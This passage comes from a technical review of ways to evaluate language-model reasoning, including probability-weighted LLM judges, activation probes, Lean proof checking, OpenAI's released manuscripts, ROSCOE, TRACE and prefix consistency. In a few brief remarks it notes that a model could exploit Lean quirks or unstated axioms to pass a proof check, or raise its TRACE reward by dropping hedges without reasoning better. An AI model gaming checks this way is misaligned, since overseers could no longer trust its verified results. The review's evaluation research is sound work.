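| GPT-4o, RewardBench's reasoning questions | 80.3% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all of RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench's reasoning questions | 64.8% | 81.9% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the expected score was higher for the right answer in 72% of those. Because a tie earns half credit, breaking the ties adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50) = 3.7 points, out of a total gain of 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 points out of a total gain of 7.1.

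A finer scale was not a substitute for the judges' probabilities, which contained distinctions that their stated scores missed. When the judges scored from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more often than on the coarser scale. Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%, but its accuracy stayed the same. Expected scores rounded to whole numbers on the same 1 to 99 scale tied on only 3% of pairs for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama.

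Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried subtracting a penalty for the chance of a low score. The penalty is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the expected score, where scores above the expected score have a shortfall of zero. Subtracting it lowers trace P from 4.2 to 3.8 and trace R from 4.2 to 2.8. This seems sensible for proofs, where a 20% chance of a fatal error should count for more than a few small faults. The penalty changed accuracy on chat answers by less than a point.

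*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's separate scores for two answers conflict with its direct comparison of them, including cases where only one of the two methods gives a tie. Llama-3.1-70B's whole-number scores from 1 to 5 conflicted with its comparisons on 23.3% of pairs. Weighting the scores by probability, in the style of the 2023 summary-grading method G-EVAL, reduced conflicts to 15.8%. TrustJudge's own method, which has the judge score on a 100-point scale and takes the expected score, reduced them to 14.9%, a further drop of less than one percentage point.

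Some of this reduction comes from how the measure works. If two answers get the same score but one wins the comparison, the pair always counts as a conflict. Breaking the tie at random would remove half of those conflicts without making the judge better. Accuracy improved much less than consistency. On the 5-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer to the human-checked reference than the plain score was in 51.8% of cases for Llama-3.1-70B and 50.3% for GPT-4o.

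Probabilities also help when a judge compares two answers in both orders. Suppose it gives answer A a 55% chance of being better when A comes first and 20% when A comes second. Evaluators usually record such contradictory verdicts as a tie, but A's average probability is 37.5%, which favours B. In one test by Wang, Zhang and Choi, combining the probabilities before choosing a winner raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. Wang, Song and colleagues found that a similar method also made circular preferences less common.

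### Explanations and overconfidence

A written explanation narrows the judge's distribution of scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the distribution's standard deviation on RewardBench, with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Adding an explanation reduced it from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B.

This happens because the final probabilities depend on the text already in the reply. Suppose 60% of the explanations a judge might write for a trace end in approval and 40% in rejection, each with near certainty. After the judge writes one explanation, its probability of approval is close to 0 or 1. To recover the 60%, an evaluator would have to sample many explanations and average the results, which takes as much computation as repeated voting.

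Explanations often lowered accuracy too. The accuracy of Llama's expected scores on RewardBench fell from 79.3% to 72.7% with an explanation, and when judges gave scores, leaving out the explanation worked better in 30 of 40 comparisons. But smaller judges usually needed the explanation when they had to name the better of two answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi used short explanations and tested preferences between answers, but in Ospanov and colleagues' olympiad study, a trained reasoning mode greatly improved the grading. Evaluators of hard proofs may therefore have to accept a narrower distribution to get a better verdict.

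If a judge is calibrated, 80% of the traces it gives a 0.8 probability of being sound are sound. Calibration matters when an evaluator averages the probabilities into a pass rate or automatically accepts every trace above 0.95. Finding the 50 most doubtful traces only requires the probabilities to rank the traces correctly.

Wang, Zhang and Choi measure calibration by squared error, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 or 0. They convert each pair of score distributions into such a probability. On RewardBench, using expected scores reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.118 to 0.102. This reduction is weak evidence of better calibration, because squared error also rewards accuracy. Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time. One always reports 90% confidence and is perfectly calibrated, with an error of 0.090. The other always reports 99% and is badly overconfident,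 but its error is only 0.098.

The data in *Auditing the Judge* allow a more direct check of calibration. Gulati and Wunder had three open models judge their own answers to mathematics problems. Between 68% and 96% of the verdict probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, even though the judges wrote no explanation before giving their verdicts. The lowest share, 68%, was for Llama 3.1 8B on the MATH dataset. If those extreme probabilities were calibrated, at least 98% of the verdicts they accompany would be right, so Llama would have judged at least two-thirds of all its answers correctly. It judged about 52% correctly, which is hardly better than guessing.

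Such a judge can still rank answers usefully. Llama's pass/fail verdicts on MATH had an AUROC of 0.52, while its verdict probabilities from the same run reached 0.70. Much of the extra information lies in differences between probabilities such as 0.990 and 0.999, so storing only two decimal places loses it. An evaluator with labelled traces can convert the probabilities into realistic pass rates without changing the ranking.

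### A probe on the judge's internal state

Gulati and Wunder also tested whether the activations hold information that the verdict probability leaves out. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each solved problems from GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set. Each model then judged whether its own solutions were correct. The comparison worked as follows:

1. At the point where the judge is about to give its verdict, record the output of every attention head. Attention heads are parts of the model that collect information from earlier tokens, and these models have hundreds or more.
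2. On the training problems, measure how well each head's output separates correct answers from wrong ones, and keep the best 32 heads.
3. Train a small neural network to predict from these heads whether the answer is correct. This is the probe.
4. On new problems, rank the answers once by the probe's score and once by the verdict probability, and send the lowest 5% in each ranking for review.

The last column of the table shows the same type of probe after training on the other dataset.

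| AUROC | Verdict | Verdict probability | Probe | Probe from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| Gemma, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| Llama, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

In five of the six cases, replacing the verdict with its probability improved AUROC more than replacing the probability with the probe did. The exception was Llama on MATH, where the two gains were about equal. Using the probability also needed no labels.

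The next table gives the share of all wrong answers that a reviewer would find by reading the lowest 5%. The "most possible" column assumes a perfect ranking.

| | Answers that were wrong | Found with verdict probability | Found with probe | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 62% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 28% |
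| Gemma, MATH | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27% |
| Qwen, MATH | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 19% |
| Llama, MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10% |

The probe found a larger share of the errors than the verdict probability did in all six cases, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. For Gemma on GSM8K, a reviewer reading 66 answers would find 21 of the 80 wrong ones using the verdict probability and 39 using the probe. The error rate among the unread answers would be 4.7% with the verdict probability and 3.3% with the probe.

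The gains on MATH look small partly because reviewing 5% of answers can catch only a small share of the errors when errors are common. For Llama, nearly every answer the probe selected for review was wrong, compared with about 79% of those selected by verdict probability. The probe's advantage was less consistent at 10% review, where it was statistically clear in only four of the six cases.

Gulati and Wunder tested the scores on a harder task, choosing which answers to recompute. They used each score to pick 10% of the GSM8K problems, and the model solved those five more times and took the majority answer. Picking problems with the probe instead of the verdict probability raised Llama's accuracy by 1.2 points but did not improve Gemma's. Finding a wrong answer helps here only if the model can get the problem right on another attempt.

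### Why AUROC can hide the difference

For Qwen on GSM8K, the probe finds 9 points more of the errors than the verdict probability does at 5% review, even though its AUROC is slightly lower (0.858 against 0.873, a difference that could be chance). This is possible because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while a 5% review covers only the bottom of it.

For example, suppose two scores each rank 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong:

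| | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the wrong answers, counting from the lowest score | 1–5 and 24–28 | 10–19 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers found by reading the lowest 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong answers found by reading the lowest 20 | 5 | 10 |

X is much better for someone who can read five answers, and Y is much better for someone who can read 20. Gulati and Wunder prove a general relationship. If π is the share of wrong answers, then the share of errors found, averaged over every review budget from 0% to 100%, is

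π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

In the example, this is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86 for both scores. AUROC therefore gives the range from 80% to 85% of answers reviewed as much weight as the range from 0% to 5%, although hardly anyone who uses a judge to save work would read 80% of the answers. An evaluator who can review only a fixed share of the answers should compare scores at that share.

### What the probe learned

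The labels in this study record only whether the final answer matched the reference, so the probe learned to check answers. A probe for reasoning quality would need traces with human-labeled steps, as in PRM800K, and it might do better or worse than this one.

Some of the signal is also visible in the solution's text. A detector using seven surface features, such as the solution's length and number of digits, had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80. For Llama, it beat the judge's verdict probability on both datasets. Like the probe, the detector was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the verdict probability required no labels. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a fairer test would use the same labels to train a classifier that combines the verdict probability with other visible signals. The probe uses more than these seven features, since it kept most of its accuracy after they removed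 whatever the features could predict linearly.

When the probe was moved to the other dataset, its AUROC fell in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.27, and it did worse than the plain verdict probability in five. The runs on the two datasets also differed in the numerical precision of the model's weights and in the maximum reply length, so the study can't show which change caused the drop. The data, the precision and the length limit can all change when a team moves a model from testing into use.

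### Judges misled by appearance

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested probes on LLMBar-adversarial, where verdicts are least accurate. In this harder part of LLMBar, the worse of two answers looks better. Across 50 open-weight judges, verdicts agreed with the human label on 45.6% of pairs, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. Probes on the same judges' activations agreed with it on 84.6%.

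That figure overstates what the probes found. On this benchmark the better answer is usually the shorter one, and a rule that always chose the shorter answer would score 79.9%. A probe trained on labelled pairs can learn the same rule. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed from the activations everything that could be predicted linearly from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. The probes then scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% after training on randomly shuffled labels. On pairs balanced for length, a simpler version of the probe scored 68.4%, while the judge's verdicts scored 48.2%. Some of the remaining signal could come from surface features that Mukherjee and Sitaram didn't measure.

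The judges' confidence did not help to identify their errors on these pairs. Accepting only a judge's most confident verdicts would have given an accuracy of 43.1%, averaged over all possible cut-offs, slightly lower than the accuracy of accepting every verdict. The verdict probability helps to find errors when a judge is less confident in its wrong verdicts, but here the judges were at least as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

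The advantage was much smaller on most other benchmarks. The first column of the table shows how well a classifier that uses only length predicts the human label.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar-adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy part | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
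| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Mukherjee and Sitaram propose the length-only figure as a quick test of whether a probe is worth training. Across the eight benchmarks, the figure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a simpler probe's gain over the plain verdict. They suggest a threshold of about 75%, which only three benchmarks pass. But on RewardBench 2, the length-only classifier beats the probe, so a high figure can also mean that the benchmark is easy to game.

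Mukherjee and Sitaram then tried two tasks in which judges score one answer at a time against a rubric, the format closest to a reasoning check. Both tasks use human ratings of answers in Indian languages. The probes gave no advantage. They had predicted this because a judge scoring a single answer can't favor it over another for its length or position.

An equally good explanation is that the judges couldn't do the task, so their activations held nothing for a probe to recover. The human ratings had almost no correlation with either the judges' stated scores (−0.006 and 0.013 on the two tasks) or the probes' scores (0.017 and −0.053). Each task also had only 80 rated items, few for training a probe. The result therefore doesn't show that probes would fail on reasoning traces that a judge can partly assess.

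### What decodable information shows about the judge

It is tempting to conclude from a successful probe that the judge "knew" the right verdict and failed to say so. Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that this conclusion runs together:

- Decodable: a probe can predict the human label from the activations.
- Influential: changing the activations changes the verdict.
- Used: the judge relied on that particular information when it reached its verdict.

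Their probes support the first claim. To test the second, they edited activations in 41 judges. Copying activations from a different run into the middle layers, typically a little over halfway through the network, was enough to flip a verdict. Switching off a few attention heads reduced the judges' bias towards one position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. They did not establish the third claim.

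The difference between the first and third claims matters because activations contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the verdict. A probe could probably read the length of a trace from them even if the judge ignored length. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the direction in the activations that carried length bias, the bias disappeared, but the judges agreed with the human labels no more often than before. Removing the bias didn't lead them to use the better information that the probe could read.

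A probe can also do part of the judging itself, because it learns from labels to combine information in ways the judge may never have. In *Auditing the Judge*, a small neural network always beat a simpler linear classifier on the same kind of activations, by at least 0.05 AUROC even when each used its best settings. This is consistent with the network computing something the judge had not, although the two classifiers also differed in how they were trained.

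When a model judges its own answers, its belief that an answer is right usually matches whether it is right, so a probe trained on correctness labels could have learned to detect either the belief or the correctness. To separate them, a researcher would need enough cases where the model is confident and wrong, which Gulati and Wunder did not test. A probe that detects the judge's belief would miss the same errors as the judge, including those the judge shares with the model it grades.

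### Access, labels and upkeep

Verdict probabilities take almost no computation, but an evaluator using a hosted judge can get them only if the provider returns them. Some services return only the 20 most likely tokens. Gulati and Wunder simulated this limit on their open models, and AUROC changed by less than 0.0001 because "yes" and "no" were nearly always among the 20. The limit could matter more on a 100-point scale, where the probability is spread across many scores.

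If the service returns no probabilities, the evaluator can sample the verdict repeatedly and count the passes. This works poorly when the judge is very confident, because probabilities of 0.990 and 0.999 would both usually produce 16 passes in 16 samples.

Probes require the judge's activations, so in practice the judge must be an open-weight model. The graded model can remain closed, because the probe uses only the activations the judge produces while processing the trace. Human labels are harder to obtain. Gulati and Wunder used about 7,000 labelled answers per model and dataset. They could label these automatically against reference answers, but a person would have to read each trace to label its reasoning. Mukherjee and Sitaram got useful results from 256 labels with a much smaller probe, which learns only 41 numbers when the judge has 24 billion parameters.

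The same labels could instead be used to improve the judge. With 256 labels, four judges averaged 55.0% accuracy without changes, 63.4% with the small probe and 72.4% after light fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a small set of added weights). But in a test with 3,349 labels, retraining all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter judge lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 65.9%, while a probe reached 75.3%. Mukherjee and Sitaram did not tune the retraining procedure, so a better one might have avoided the drop.

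Evaluators also need to recheck a probe whenever its setting changes. A new version of the judge has different activations, so the evaluator has to train the probe again. Even with the same judge, a probe trained on one benchmark can fail on another. When Mukherjee and Sitaram moved probes from LLMBar to RewardBench 2, the probes did 29 points worse than the judges' own verdicts. Gulati and Wunder recommend going back to the verdict probability when the evaluator has no labelled examples from the new setting.

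## Checking reasoning without an external language-model judge

A probe still depends on a judge, because it reads that judge's activations. Other methods work without a judge by checking a formal proof, computing a score from the trace, or running the graded model again. They avoid many of the problems in the earlier sections, but most still involve a model at some point, and all depend on choices people make.

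### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs in a formal language, where every statement has one exact meaning. Lean is a widely used example. The evaluator gives it a statement and a proof, and it either accepts the proof or reports an error where a step fails. A small program called the kernel makes the final decision by testing each step against fixed rules of logic. The evaluator has to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. If a model produces a hundred guesses, the kernel will accept only those that prove the statement.

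The weak point is the statement itself. The earlier claim that n² + n is even for every integer n looks like this in Lean, where ℤ stands for the integers:

`theorem sum_even (n : ℤ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n)`

The kernel can't tell whether a formal statement matches the problem someone had in mind. A person or a model has to translate the problem, and the translation can go wrong in several ways:

- The scope is too narrow. With ℕ (the natural numbers) instead of ℤ, the theorem no longer covers negative integers.
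- The assumptions contradict each other. If the statement also assumes n < n, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.
- A symbol has an unexpected meaning. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0.

A proof can also assume the hard part as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, and a simple command lists every axiom a proof uses. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) wrote that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also warned that a model could exploit quirks of Lean, for example by putting inconsistent variables before the theorem, though he said this had been rare.

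To check a translation, a person needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof. A rejected proof is harder to interpret than an accepted one, because the original argument may be sound but use a theorem that nobody has formalised yet, or the translator may have made a mistake. Lean's specificity is close to 100% for the formal statement, but its sensitivity to sound arguments in ordinary prose can be much lower.

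### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI describes Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promises more as it obtains them. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, OpenAI warns in the online repository's documentation that some of the unformalised results could have problems. The announcement doesn't include this warning.

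Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the 372 results, or about 156, had a complete Lean proof. They added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would reject a formal version of that argument. It would also limit the spread of such an error, because a formal proof can use only results that Lean has checked or that the proof lists as assumptions.

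A missing Lean proof is not evidence of an error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of OpenAI's results to be correct or fixable. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean check. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the checked manuscripts first.

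A model often does the translating too. When OpenAI released ten other results in August, the model that had found the arguments also formalised them, according to a company statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. A model that misunderstood a problem could put the same misunderstanding into the written proof and the formal statement, and Lean would accept the result. This is the same shared-error problem, but a reader has a short statement to check instead of a long argument.

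Even when a theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, Lean may not have checked the written reasoning. In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

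In that case, Lean's acceptance supports the theorem but leaves the paper's argument unchecked. The same can happen with a reasoning trace. If a model writes its steps directly in Lean, the kernel checks those steps. If it writes in English and someone formalises the result separately, the Lean proof is closer to an answer check, because the English steps could be unsound even though the result is correct.

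Formalising long proofs used to take too much work for this kind of grading. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page paper, which took OpenAI 17 hours. The estimate works out to 800 hours per page and relies on a rough guess that a page of research takes 20 times as long as a page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook calls the difference a fall in cost of four orders of magnitude, but he compares hours of human labour with elapsed time. The cost of OpenAI's 17 hours depends on how much computation ran in parallel.

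### ROSCOE and other scores from small models

Most reasoning is not mathematical enough to check in Lean, so researchers have looked for scores that a program can compute from ordinary text. ROSCOE, by Golovneva and colleagues, is an early example. It takes the source text and the trace and returns 14 scores, which cover qualities such as similarity to the source, contradictions and grammar. It uses small models to compute them. One turns text into lists of numbers so that passages can be compared by meaning, another estimates the probability of a contradiction, and GPT-2 measures how predictable the wording is.

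In *ReScorer*, Mohta, de Silva and colleagues (2024) tested ROSCOE on explanations a language model had written for classifying Amazon products. They created most of the bad examples by attaching an explanation to the wrong product. The average of ROSCOE's 14 scores had a rank correlation of only 0.02 with the correct labels, while a language-model judge reached 0.55. Their own method, which learns from labelled examples how to weight the 14 scores, reached 0.62 and cost 89% less than the judge.

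That result mostly shows that the weighted scores can detect mismatched text. On the human-rated explanations alone, the new method's correlation was −0.11, although the test set contained only about ten bad explanations of this kind. Mohta and colleagues give the example of an explanation about whether a vegetable oil is for cooking or personal use. Checking it essentially requires solving the classification problem, which these small models can't reliably do.

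### How much each step raises the probability of the right answer

Another measure tracks the probability of the correct answer as the trace goes on. Ton and colleagues proposed an information-theoretic version in 2024. For a single trace, the simplest form is

gain of step t = log₂ p(t) − log₂ p(t − 1)

Here p(t) is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer after the question and the first t steps. A gain of 1 bit means that the step doubled this probability. The gains add up to log₂ of the final probability divided by the initial one. With invented probabilities, the traces for 16/64 might score as follows:

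| Trace | Before step 1 | After step 1 | After step 2 | Gains in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: divides by 16, then works out 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | +1, +1 |
| B: cancels the sixes, then writes 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +2, 0 |
| C: divides by 16, then slips on 64/16 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | +1, −3 |

Unlike a pass/fail verdict, the measure gives C credit for its method and shows where C went wrong. But B gets the same total as A, and B's invalid step has the highest gain in the table. The measure rewards progress towards the answer whether or not the step is valid, so a miracle step, where the correct answer appears without justification, would also score well.

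It also underrates sound steps when the model already gives the answer a high probability. If that probability starts at 0.95, the whole trace can gain at most log₂(1/0.95) = 0.07 bits. A step that checks earlier work may gain nothing, even if a careful reader would want it.

The evaluator needs a correct reference answer, a rule for dividing the trace into steps, and a model that supplies probabilities. The graded model can supply the probabilities if the evaluator has access to them. If another model supplies them, replacing that model can change the scores, just as replacing a judge can. A wrong reference answer would make the steps of a sound trace look harmful.

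### TRACE and its correlation with accuracy

*Toulmin-based Reasoning Assessment through Constructive Elements for LLM CoT Evaluation* (2026) presents TRACE, a method that scores the form of an argument without needing the correct answer. It draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, in which data support a claim and a warrant explains why they support it. TRACE adds labels for the writer's comments on their own thinking, such as "monitoring" for remarks about how the work is going.

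A program splits the trace into sentences, and a classifier gives each sentence any of eight labels. The score is then

TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

- V is the average match between each sentence's labels and a list of approved combinations. A plain claim scores 1, while a claim with a qualifier such as "perhaps" scores 0.5.
- C = ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1). Moving from a warrant to a claim is good, and moving from monitoring to a qualifier is bad.

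TRACE still uses a language model to label the parts of the argument. This classifier is DeBERTa, a small model trained on about 100,000 sentences labelled by GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The score therefore depends on what those larger models labelled as warrants, although neither has to run when TRACE grades a new trace. An evaluator can also keep the classifier fixed.

Three researchers labelled 400 sentences to test the classifier. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.67, and the classifier's average F1 score against their labels was also 0.67. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true labels that the classifier finds. The two figures aren't comparable, because kappa corrects for chance agreement and F1 does not, so the match doesn't show that the classifier is close to the limit of human agreement, as the paper suggests. The classifier scored lowest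 on warrants (0.55), the sentences that connect the evidence to the conclusion.

On 26,300 question-answer samples from seven models and 39 benchmarks, TRACE had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy. *TRACE* concludes that logically sound reasoning leads to better answers. The correlation doesn't establish this, because the score never tests whether the reasoning is sound. Consider two short arguments:

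- The fraction is 16/64. A factor shared by the top and bottom cancels. So the fraction equals 1/4.
- The fraction is 16/64. A digit shared by the top and bottom cancels. So the fraction equals 1/4.

Both arguments consist of data, a warrant and a claim. If the classifier labels them that way and the step from data to warrant counts as neutral, V is 1, C is 0.75, and both score 0.925.

Question difficulty could produce much of the correlation. Models probably hedge more on hard questions and also get more of them wrong, and TRACE lowers the score for hedging. Suppose every trace on an easy benchmark scores 0.85 and every trace on a hard one scores 0.65, whether the answer is right or wrong. If accuracy is 90% on the easy benchmark and 30% on the hard one, average scores will correlate perfectly with accuracy across the two, but the score can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones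 within either benchmark.

Accuracy is also the wrong standard, because a score that matched it perfectly would only check answers and would pass trace B. A better test would use human-labelled steps to compare TRACE scores for sound and unsound traces that reach the same correct answer to the same question.

TRACE may still be useful in training. Training on GSM8K with TRACE as part of the reward produced a 9.9% improvement over the base model and did better than a reward for accuracy alone, which is evidence that it helped the model reach correct answers. But a model could also raise its TRACE score by dropping its hedges without reasoning any better, so a rising score during training would be hard to interpret.

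### Restarting the model partway through

Prefix consistency checks whether a model reaches the same answer again from the middle of its own reasoning. In the main experiments by Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, the procedure was:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer.
2. A program removes the last quarter of the trace.
3. The model continues from the cut and gives an answer again.
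4. The program checks whether the two answers match.

Iwase and colleagues tested five reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science problems. In all 20 combinations, correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones. The table includes the highest and lowest AUROC and the highest rate at which wrong answers recurred.

| Model and problems | Correct answers that recurred | Wrong answers that recurred | AUROC |
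|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron3-30B, Brumo 2025 | 75.6% | 15.3% | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% | 0.67 |
| Nemotron2-9B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% | 0.54 |

With one restart, an answer either recurs or doesn't, so AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two recurrence rates. More restarts would give a finer score. Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC of six signals in 15 of the 20 combinations. In three of the other five, all with Nemotron2-9B, the model's own probability that its answer was true did better.

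A changed answer can be more informative than a repeated one. Suppose half of GPT-OSS-120B's answers to a problem are correct, and correct and incorrect answers recur at the AIME rates in the table. About 61% of the repeated answers would then be correct, compared with 11% of the changed ones. An evaluator could therefore use the method to find doubtful answers, but should not treat a repeated answer as confirmed.

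The method can also improve majority voting. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the correct one appears in 30% of attempts, so an ordinary vote would choose the wrong one. Pairs with two different answers cancel out because each answer gets the same weight, so the pairs that repeat an answer decide the vote. With the FrontierScience rates for GPT-OSS-120B, those pairs favour the correct answer, 0.30 × 0.660 = 0.198 against 0.70 × 0.223 = 0.156. Across the experiments, weighted voting matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

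A model can still be consistently wrong. It may misread the question the same way every time or rely on something false it learned in training. The mistake may also be in the three-quarters of the trace that is kept, and the new ending is then likely to repeat it. The published recurrence rates average only over problems where a model gave at least one correct and one wrong answer, so they leave out problems that the model gets wrong on every attempt.

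Prefix consistency also doesn't evaluate the steps. If the model cancels the sixes before the cut, it will probably write 1/4 again. The method needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out most essays and written proofs. The evaluator must be able to restart the graded model from its own trace, which developers of hosted models may not allow. The evaluator also chooses where to cut and how many times to restart.

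### Comparing the alternatives

Only the proof assistant tests whether every step follows, and it checks only the formal version of an argument. The other methods are easier to apply to existing traces, but they measure properties related to sound reasoning, such as textual similarity, argument structure or the likelihood of a correct answer, rather than soundness itself.

| Method | Domain covered | Reference needed | Outside model needed | Output |
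|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Mathematics and other claims that someone can formalise | A faithful formal statement, but no known solution | None for the check, often one for the translation | Accept or reject |
| ROSCOE | Text with a source to compare it with | The source text, but no reference solution | Several small models | 14 scores |
| Step information | Questions with a known answer | The correct answer | None if the graded model's probabilities are available | A gain or loss for each step |
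| TRACE | Most written arguments | None | A small classifier, trained on labels from two larger models | A score from 0 to 1 |
| Prefix consistency | Questions with answers that a program can compare | None | None | Match or no match with one restart, a graded score with more |
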